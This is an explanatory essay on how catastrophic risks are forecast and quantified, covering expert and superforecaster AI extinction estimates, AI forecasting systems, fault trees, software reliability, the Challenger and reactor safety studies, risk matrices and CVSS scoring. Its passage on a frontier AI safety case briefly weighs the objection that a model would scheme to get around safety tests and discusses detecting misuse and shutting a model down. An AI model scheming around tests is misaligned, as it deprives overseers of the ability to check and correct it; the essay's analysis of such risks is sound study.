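The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress do not show that they were also right about extinction. If the danger depends mainly on how soon powerful AI arrives, their better understanding of its pace is a reason to give their extinction forecasts somewhat more weight. But four related questions are a small sample, and the results greatly surprised both groups. Across all the questions in their fields, the specialists were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Most importantly, participants'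 accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same results to test expert judgment against two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters had spent months on the tournament but beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

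This is a good argument for checking any expert's estimate against a mechanical one, but a weaker argument for replacing the expert, because the questions favored the rules. Many were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will be right in most years but miss every new kind of disaster, much as the option model worked well until October 1987. No one can extrapolate a trend in AI catastrophes until some have happened.

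More recent surveys suggest that evidence can bring the two groups closer where argument failed. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked another panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. By 2026 the two groups' forecasts were nearly identical, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They probably converged mainly because the panelists had seen nine months of rapid progress between the surveys. The question was about AI's impact, though, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

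### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every AI system.

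In late August 2026, an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such contests to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

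ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar but more disputable result. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute had itself warned that the comparison was becoming less reliable with age. Good Judgment's claim that Metaculus's professionals were leading "by a large margin" was weaker, because it was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

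It also argued that many of the questions were easy to answer from databases, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. For AI risk, this matters more than which forecasters are ahead. De Neufville thinks the machines' great advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. No such records exist for AI catastrophes.

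Many forecasts about AI can still be scored. The scenario *AI 2027* made dated predictions about AI progress, and two people who worked on it later graded those for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and by July 2026 they thought 75% was closer. The tournament's participants had instead underestimated progress. Anyone using these forecasts can now correct for either error, which is the main practical benefit of stating forecasts as numbers.

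### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that forecasting works in other areas but deny that it works for AI existential risk. They argue that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom to those people, so a forecaster whose probability supports a restriction must be able to convince a skeptic. They think there are only three ways to do this.

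A forecaster can base a risk estimate on similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or calculate it from a reliable theory. The past cases proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Scientists can calculate asteroid risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a large one will occur. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

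The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment and to trust it because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something so different. They add that one cannot tell from a record whether someone exaggerates small risks. If an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%, the expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary luck on other questions. They imagine two forecasters who both always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that reliably telling which was better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure.

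Those figures overstate the difficulty because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. It is also possible to check more directly whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the estimates were probably too high, because if they were right, this would happen only about 5% of the time. This check is hard to apply to AI because nobody has 300 separate extinction risks to ask about. Safety engineers face a similar limit with very rare accidents.

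Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate higher. They acknowledge reasons for underestimates too but do not examine them, because they think those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof.

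Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers get much from the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They write that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. The form of the question can also affect the estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its staff thought that tournament participants would be less susceptible to this effect, but the institute had not tested them.

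### Replies to the argument

A reader who commented on the essay noted that uncertainty affects the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event without precedent. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to do some good if the risk is high. Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a political choice. It is reasonable in many cases, but the unreliability of the estimates alone does not justify it.

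A very uncertain probability can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The precaution is worth buying if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.01 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 3% would need the precaution to remove 1/300 of the risk, and someone who puts it at 0.38% would need it to remove about 1/40. Both might well buy it. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned somewhat like this. When the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce catastrophic risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The disagreement matters much more for a measure as costly as halting AI development, the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

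Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping the numbers but having experts rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the strength of the evidence against it. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides revealed, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, but a person who had to give a single probability might say one in three. Similarly, an estimate of 25% could come from an expert with solid evidence on both sides or from one who knows almost nothing. Lohn's method would let a policymaker tell these experts apart, although each would still be reporting a personal judgment that nobody can check.

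Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and allow that forecasts may be useful to companies. An AI developer can use a rough probability to choose between two safeguards without convincing a skeptic, but if it publishes the number to justify a release, it has to convince skeptics and specify what the number assumes. A second reader of the essay noted that the chance of an asteroid disaster has a clear meaning if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A developer's "1%" could be the risk with its current safeguards, with those it has promised or with none, and these risks could easily differ by more than the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates did.

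## Very small probabilities in safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants often have to show that an accident is so unlikely that they should never see one. They can't check that probability against a long run of outcomes, as forecasters can, so they calculate it from the rates of smaller, more frequent failures. These calculations have helped them find weak points in complicated machines. The overall accident probabilities are much harder to trust, and testing usually can't confirm them for software.

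### How a fault tree works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An event tree starts with a first failure and branches out to its possible consequences.

Suppose a plant is in danger if it loses all electric power. The outside supply fails about once in ten years. The backup has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. A single control panel starts them both, and it fails 1 time in 1,000. Engineers multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add them when any one failure is enough. Adding is nearly exact if the probabilities are small.

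| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The backup fails | 0.0001 + 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| The plant loses all power in a given year | 0.1 × 0.0011 | 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000 |

Most of the risk comes from the generators' shared panel. Buying generators that fail half as often reduces the yearly risk only to about 1 in 9,800, while giving each generator its own panel reduces it to about 1 in 83,000. An engineer can tell which change is better without knowing exactly how often the outside supply fails, because that figure affects both options equally.

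The 1 in 83,000 figure is much less reliable than the advice to buy a second panel. The calculation treats generator failures as independent, but a flood or a mechanic's repeated mistake could disable both generators. If one generator failure in ten has a shared cause, the yearly risk rises back to about 1 in 9,000. A plant can easily collect data on how often one generator fails to start, but it has far fewer cases of two failing together. The tree also leaves out any causes that nobody thought of.

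### How much testing a tiny probability needs

Testing a system without seeing a failure only sets an upper limit on its failure rate. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

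A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To demonstrate this rate by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need to run the system for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

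*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and engineers can rarely test more than ten because such systems are so expensive.

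Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, which is to project forward the decline in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. But even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years across the six programs they looked at, because the bugs that remain after the early fixes are the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

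Software also lacks some of the protections that engineers use elsewhere. Engineers can make a beam three times as strong as it needs to be, and they know roughly what stresses will break it, but no one knows how to build a similar safety margin into a program. A program fails because of a design mistake that has been there from the start, and the mistake may only show up under an unusual combination of inputs.

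Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. On their analysis, an observer who knows nothing about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds of a million failure-free hours after the same test, an observer must already have believed that the program was that reliable. The final estimate then comes almost entirely from the prior belief.

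A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will meet the required standard. If its last ten products all met the standard and we knew nothing else about its methods, the chance that the next one would too is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it would not. Having separate teams write several versions of a program improves reliability, but by much less than if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all this evidence together fell well short of what was needed for the strictest requirements.

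They did not conclude that very reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches, which contain complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But people learned this from many switches in use, and an aircraft maker needs to know how reliable its software is before the aircraft carries passengers.

### Approval without the number

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their message still held. In their rough paraphrase of the aviation industry's approach to software, the rules call for a tiny failure probability, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, and so regulators accept other, insufficient evidence. They note that some people called this a caricature. If it is roughly right, the rules are a good example of settlement. Engineers follow the prescribed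 practices and regulators check that they did, so an aircraft can fly without anyone establishing its failure rate.

Other industries have a similar difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that demonstrating extreme reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still didn't agree on what failure rate they could claim after following its practices.

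Some practitioners concluded that nobody should ask for probabilities of design faults, because asking wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others cited the 1993 paper in defense of the existing rules. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions. They consider it useful for a calculation to show that engineers have little reason for confidence before a system enters service. Officials can then decide openly whether to accept the risk or set a less demanding target.

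Reliability targets had become more demanding. The designers of a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulator and the program that checked the answers were correct. Littlewood and Strigini think the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, so a developer can raise it by choosing a design that is easier to test. They corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000.

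### The Space Shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

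The table gives the estimates that Feynman collected for the main engines alone, together with his own.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only undiscovered faults | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
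| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made a simple estimate from the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least one failure in 500 engine-missions. The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than those at Marshall, so the estimates don't divide neatly between engineers and managers.

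NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the Shuttle in 2011 and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about 1 in 68. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. With the managers' figure, it would have been about one in a million. NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle after 1986, which makes the record an imperfect test, but no reasonable allowance for this makes the managers' estimate plausible. *Columbia* broke up because foam from the external tank had damaged its wing. Feynman had studied the boosters, engines and electronics but not the tank, so an estimate based on the parts he examined would have left out this risk.

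The rougher method, counting past failures, was more accurate here. NASA's range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for early design errors and extra care, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible for a solid rocket, but not 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that because the Shuttle was crewed, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

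The risk figure that NASA managers gave in the *Challenger* case is a poor example of probabilistic risk assessment, because the NASA document that Feynman quotes contrasts numerical probabilities with "engineering judgment" and associates crewed flight with judgment. Even so, *Challenger* is sometimes used as a warning against quantification. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites it as a case of managers relying on unjustifiably precise risk figures. Feynman thought the managers either wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection and keep its funding, or sincerely believed their figure and were badly out of touch with their engineers. If the first explanation is right, the figure's main purpose was legitimacy.

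### How damage became acceptable

The joints that failed had rubber seals called O-rings, and NASA knew before the accident that hot gas had eroded some of them. On one earlier flight the erosion reached a third of the way through a ring's radius. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

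NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, based on a curve fitted to test data. Some measurements were twice the curve's value and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unremarkable, even without counting the errors in the other inputs. Feynman objected less to the model itself than to people believing its answer.

The rules for the engines weakened in a similar way. Aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure and required test engines to run for twice the approved time. NASA approved one set of blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. It later argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman acknowledged that a cracked blade might well last long enough for a safe flight, but he doubted that NASA knew this.

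The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers and managers saw damage they had not expected from the design, analyzed it, found a reason to accept it and then used it as the baseline for judging the next flight. In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

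If she is right, a reviewer who checked only whether people followed procedure would have found little wrong. Feynman thought the Shuttle's flight software was handled much better. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would, and NASA treated every error they found as serious. The difference was in how people responded to bad news, which a reviewer could have seen without a failure probability.

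### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers took probabilistic risk assessment much more seriously. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, for which a team led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen built event trees and fault trees for two American reactors. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none.

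The study's summary for the public estimated a chance of about one in a million per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance that a meteorite would. Critics objected that the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer.

A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the commission and reported in 1978. The group wanted regulators to use event trees and fault trees more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found that the summary described the full report poorly. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

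Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation then reduced the emergency water supply. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the discredited study had found that smaller leaks, ordinary equipment failures and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. The study had not examined a reactor of that design and did not predict this accident, but someone who had taken its rankings seriously would have paid more attention to that kind of failure. Official inquiries later recommended that regulators use the method more, and its reputation recovered.

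The study's engineers found neglected weaknesses and gave regulators a better idea of what to fix first. Their estimate of the accident's overall probability deserved much less trust, and the commission had presented it to the public as more certain than it was.

Later accidents test the overall estimate only loosely. By the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 accidents in that time, but there had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right, three or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which suggests that it was too low for the world as a whole. However, the Chernobyl reactor had a Soviet design that the study did not cover, and at Fukushima one tsunami caused three cores to melt, which a calculation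 for one reactor at a time would not capture.

The American record is a fairer comparison but contains less information. One large commercial reactor has had a core melt in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the study was right, the chance of this was about 20%. A single accident is consistent with any rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 90,000 per year, so after half a century it is still not possible to tell from this record whether the study's figure for American reactors was about right or ten times too low.

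### Calculating confidence in a safety argument

Engineers who cannot calculate the chance of an accident may still try to calculate how confident they are that a system is safe. They usually begin with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators adopted safety cases partly because a committee found in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. In a safety case, engineers break a main claim, such as "this aircraft is safe", into smaller claims that they can support with tests or analysis. An assessor then assigns a degree of confidence to each smaller claim, and a formula combines these degrees of confidence.

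Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such formulas for NASA. Most inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to these examples and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. They could not construct a fair test for the other three.

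The table shows one of the nine. The measure is how well the evidence supports the claim of safety, from 0 to 1.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with reasonably good evidence for each | 0.80 |
| The same hazards, but the evidence on one is almost certainly inadequate | 0.77 |
| As in the row above, but with 19 of the hazards described as one | 0.08 |

In the second version, the good evidence about other hazards hides a serious problem. An aircraft with twenty well-controlled hazards and one uncontrolled one can still crash. The third version describes the same machine and the same evidence as the second, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.08 comes entirely from how the analyst divided the hazards.

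With another method, assessors with 0.1% confidence that their list of hazards was complete would still get 86% confidence that the system was safe. Near-total confidence that the list was complete would raise the result only to 90%. A third method relied on a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether different people had written and checked a list of hazards and whether there was information on their competence. Two engineers could have earned the top rating even if that information showed they had long been incompetent.

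Only two of the methods came with evidence from people other than those who proposed them. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-step scale. The formula's results differed from their judgments by about one step, which is encouraging because the students' own judgments varied by about as much when they judged the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the formula, and agreement with students is weak evidence that a system is safe. For the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but none had data on whether it did.

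Graydon and Holloway proposed better tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar answers, harmless differences in wording or layout should not change the answer, and systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. Only the last of these directly tests accuracy, because a method that always answered "medium" would pass the first two.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied that the confidence score should be calculated last. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound, so an argument with one hopeless claim would fail before anyone calculated a score. They also consider the example of merged hazards contrived, because real hazards usually divide naturally. Their reply answers much of the criticism, but it relies on reviewers' judgment to catch the bad cases, and the comparison between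 confidence scores and accidents is still missing.

The choice of formula still matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If the claims are independent and all must be true, the combined confidence is 61%. If each is a separate, independent reason to believe the main claim, it is 99.7%. Which formula is correct depends on the argument, so an assessor who misunderstands how the claims are related could report near certainty when there should be serious doubt.

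### A safety case for an AI model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to an AI model. It starts from a published template for arguing that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the necessary abilities. It focuses on a small part of that argument, the claim that the developer could notice someone using the model for a new kind of attack and take it offline within seven days.

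The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five, and then shut the model down within one. Barrett and colleagues illustrated the method with assumed probabilities for these steps. After allowing for doubts about the conditions attached to each step, they had 48% confidence in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in shutdown. Multiplying these gives about 22%. A more cautious formula, which adds up the doubts, gives zero.

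They then calculated that for this part of the argument to reach 95% confidence, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If a full safety case had seventy such components, all necessary and independent, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify so much confidence in claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. They acknowledged that an argument with several independent lines of support might do better.

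Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both formulas but no longer recommend them for general use, because the formulas give low answers for almost any large argument. However, they found that multiplication is exactly right for the seven-day example, in which each step depends on the one before. The 22% is therefore correctly calculated from assumed inputs.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible way to get the inputs. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 past forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasting community, though its forecasts were less extreme. They then asked the panel how likely it was that various objections to the safety case held. Its estimates were 67% for the objection that developers have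 incentives not to shut a model down, and 19% for the objection that a model would scheme to get around the tests. Over ten runs, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

That consistency among fifty copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right, because they share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes. As with human forecasters, a good record of predicting public events may not carry over to predicting an AI company's behavior in an emergency.

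Barrett and colleagues still thought developers should do this kind of assessment, because producing the numbers can improve the safety case. A team has to list the objections, decide which ones most threaten the conclusion and work on those first. The assessment also exposed a circular problem in the template. The safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can test in advance for attacks that nobody has imagined. If the monitoring might miss some of those attacks, the team has to estimate the resulting risk, which requires knowing something about them. A developer can respond to this problem, perhaps by making likely targets more resilient, whether the right figure is 22% or 60%.

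Older industries rarely rely on such estimates alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for outcomes they consider unacceptable. For example, a regulator can require a nuclear plant to survive a certain pipe break, however unlikely the break is. AI developers find it harder to guarantee that a model meets such requirements. They train the model on data instead of assembling it from parts whose functions they chose, so they have no complete design to check. Researchers are adapting fault trees and similar tools to AI, but they must first decide what counts as a part and where to get failure rates.

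## False precision and its remedies

A risk estimate has false precision when it is more exact than the evidence or the scale allows. If a team multiplies five rough guesses and reports a 3.7% chance of disaster, the figure is probably too precise, because the team could not explain why it is 3.7% rather than 2% or 8%. Fine distinctions can contain real information, though. When researchers rounded geopolitical forecasters' probabilities, the forecasts became less accurate. Those forecasters could check their numbers against events, but a team estimating the chance of a very rare accident can't practically do enough testing to find out which digits are meaningful.

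False precision in risk scores has three common sources. People do arithmetic with ratings that only put risks in order. They treat a score as a fact about the risk when it depends heavily on who did the scoring. And they multiply uncertain estimates without working out how the uncertainty grows.

### Arithmetic on ranks

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that the grades in a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In the simplest matrix, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1. A risk is high if both are above 0.5, medium if one is, and low if neither is. Expected loss is likelihood times severity.

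| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| D | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Medium |

A team that works through the high risks first will deal with B before A, although A's expected loss is about 40% larger. Risks C and D show a worse problem. In both, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, so the more severe risk is the less likely one. If every risk on a team's list fits this pattern, each low-graded risk has a larger expected loss than each medium-graded one, and the team would do better to choose at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The pattern is not unusual, since severe accidents are usually rarer than mild ones, but the reversal depends on the numbers. If likelihood and severity add up to 1.2 instead, the same matrix never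 ranks two risks in the wrong order.

A careful designer can prevent the worst reversals. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix's ranking reflects an underlying quantitative ranking only under certain conditions, although many people assume it always does. For example, a high cell should never touch a low cell, because two nearly identical risks on either side of the border would get opposite grades. If the least likely column starts at zero probability, it should not contain a high cell either, because some risks in it will have almost no expected loss. This rule is a problem for AI developers, because their worst scenarios often belong in that column.

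Engineers have a similar problem with the risk priority number. They list the ways a product can fail, rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings. The results range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those values can occur. A fatal failure rated 10, 2 and 4 gets 80, while a minor one rated 4, 5 and 5 gets 100 and therefore higher priority.

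Multiplying ratings makes sense only if a rating of 8 means twice as much as a rating of 4. If each step on the frequency scale stands for a threefold increase, a failure that moves from 2 to 4 happens 9 times as often, and one that moves from 4 to 8 happens 81 times as often. Yet either change only doubles the risk priority number. NVIDIA also multiplies three factors in its formula for AI risk, which would have the same defect if staff entered ratings instead of measured amounts.

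Some evidence suggests that people do not see the steps on AI risk scales as equal. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models rate how much harm an AI failure could do in each of 2,087 work activities, from 1 for a minor inefficiency to 5 for injury or death. Managers they interviewed saw levels 1 to 3 as increasing degrees of the same kind of trouble, but saw level 4 (a lawsuit) and level 5 as different in kind. Gao and Huang nevertheless averaged the models' ratings and rounded the result. An average of 3.25 becomes a 3, while an average of 3.75 becomes a 4, and an activity rated 4 can score no more than 0.3 for how far AI could automate it.

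### Raters who disagree

Security teams score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a victim to click on something, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or more are Critical. The method is close to pure mechanical objectivity, since two people who give the same answers always get the same score.

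People scoring the same flaw with CVSS often answer its questions differently, and one answer can change the flaw's label. A flaw that lets attackers easily take complete control of a program over the internet, provided that the victim clicks on a link, scores 8.8 (high) if the damage stays within that program's area of control and 9.6 (critical) if it spreads further. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and found that they split about 60 to 40 on this question for all five flaws on which it was tested.

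Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. They changed the severity label, such as Medium or High, in 51 of 118 ratings (43%), and 68% of them changed at least one label. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen flaws and questions that experts found troublesome, so ordinary scoring is probably more consistent, but 43% is still high for working professionals.

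Years of experience with the system did not make raters more accurate, but consulting its documentation did. About 30% had never read the documentation. One participant admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to get a Low score. That rater had reached a judgment first and used the formula to make it look calculated. Another called the system a "veneer of objectivity". About three quarters nevertheless considered the system useful, mainly as a common way to tell others how serious a flaw is.

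The disagreement also appears in official databases. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores from 266 organizations with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. For 73% of the organizations, the two scores for the typical flaw differed on at least one of eight answers. Some organizations, including Microsoft, gave different scores to flaws they had described in identical words. Some of this variation is legitimate, because two flaws can differ in ways that a short description leaves out. Zhang and colleagues also report that consistency has improved since 2025. But the accuracy of programs trained to predict severity from one source's scores could drop by 40% on another's. The programs may have learned how cautious an organization was rather than how dangerous the flaws were.

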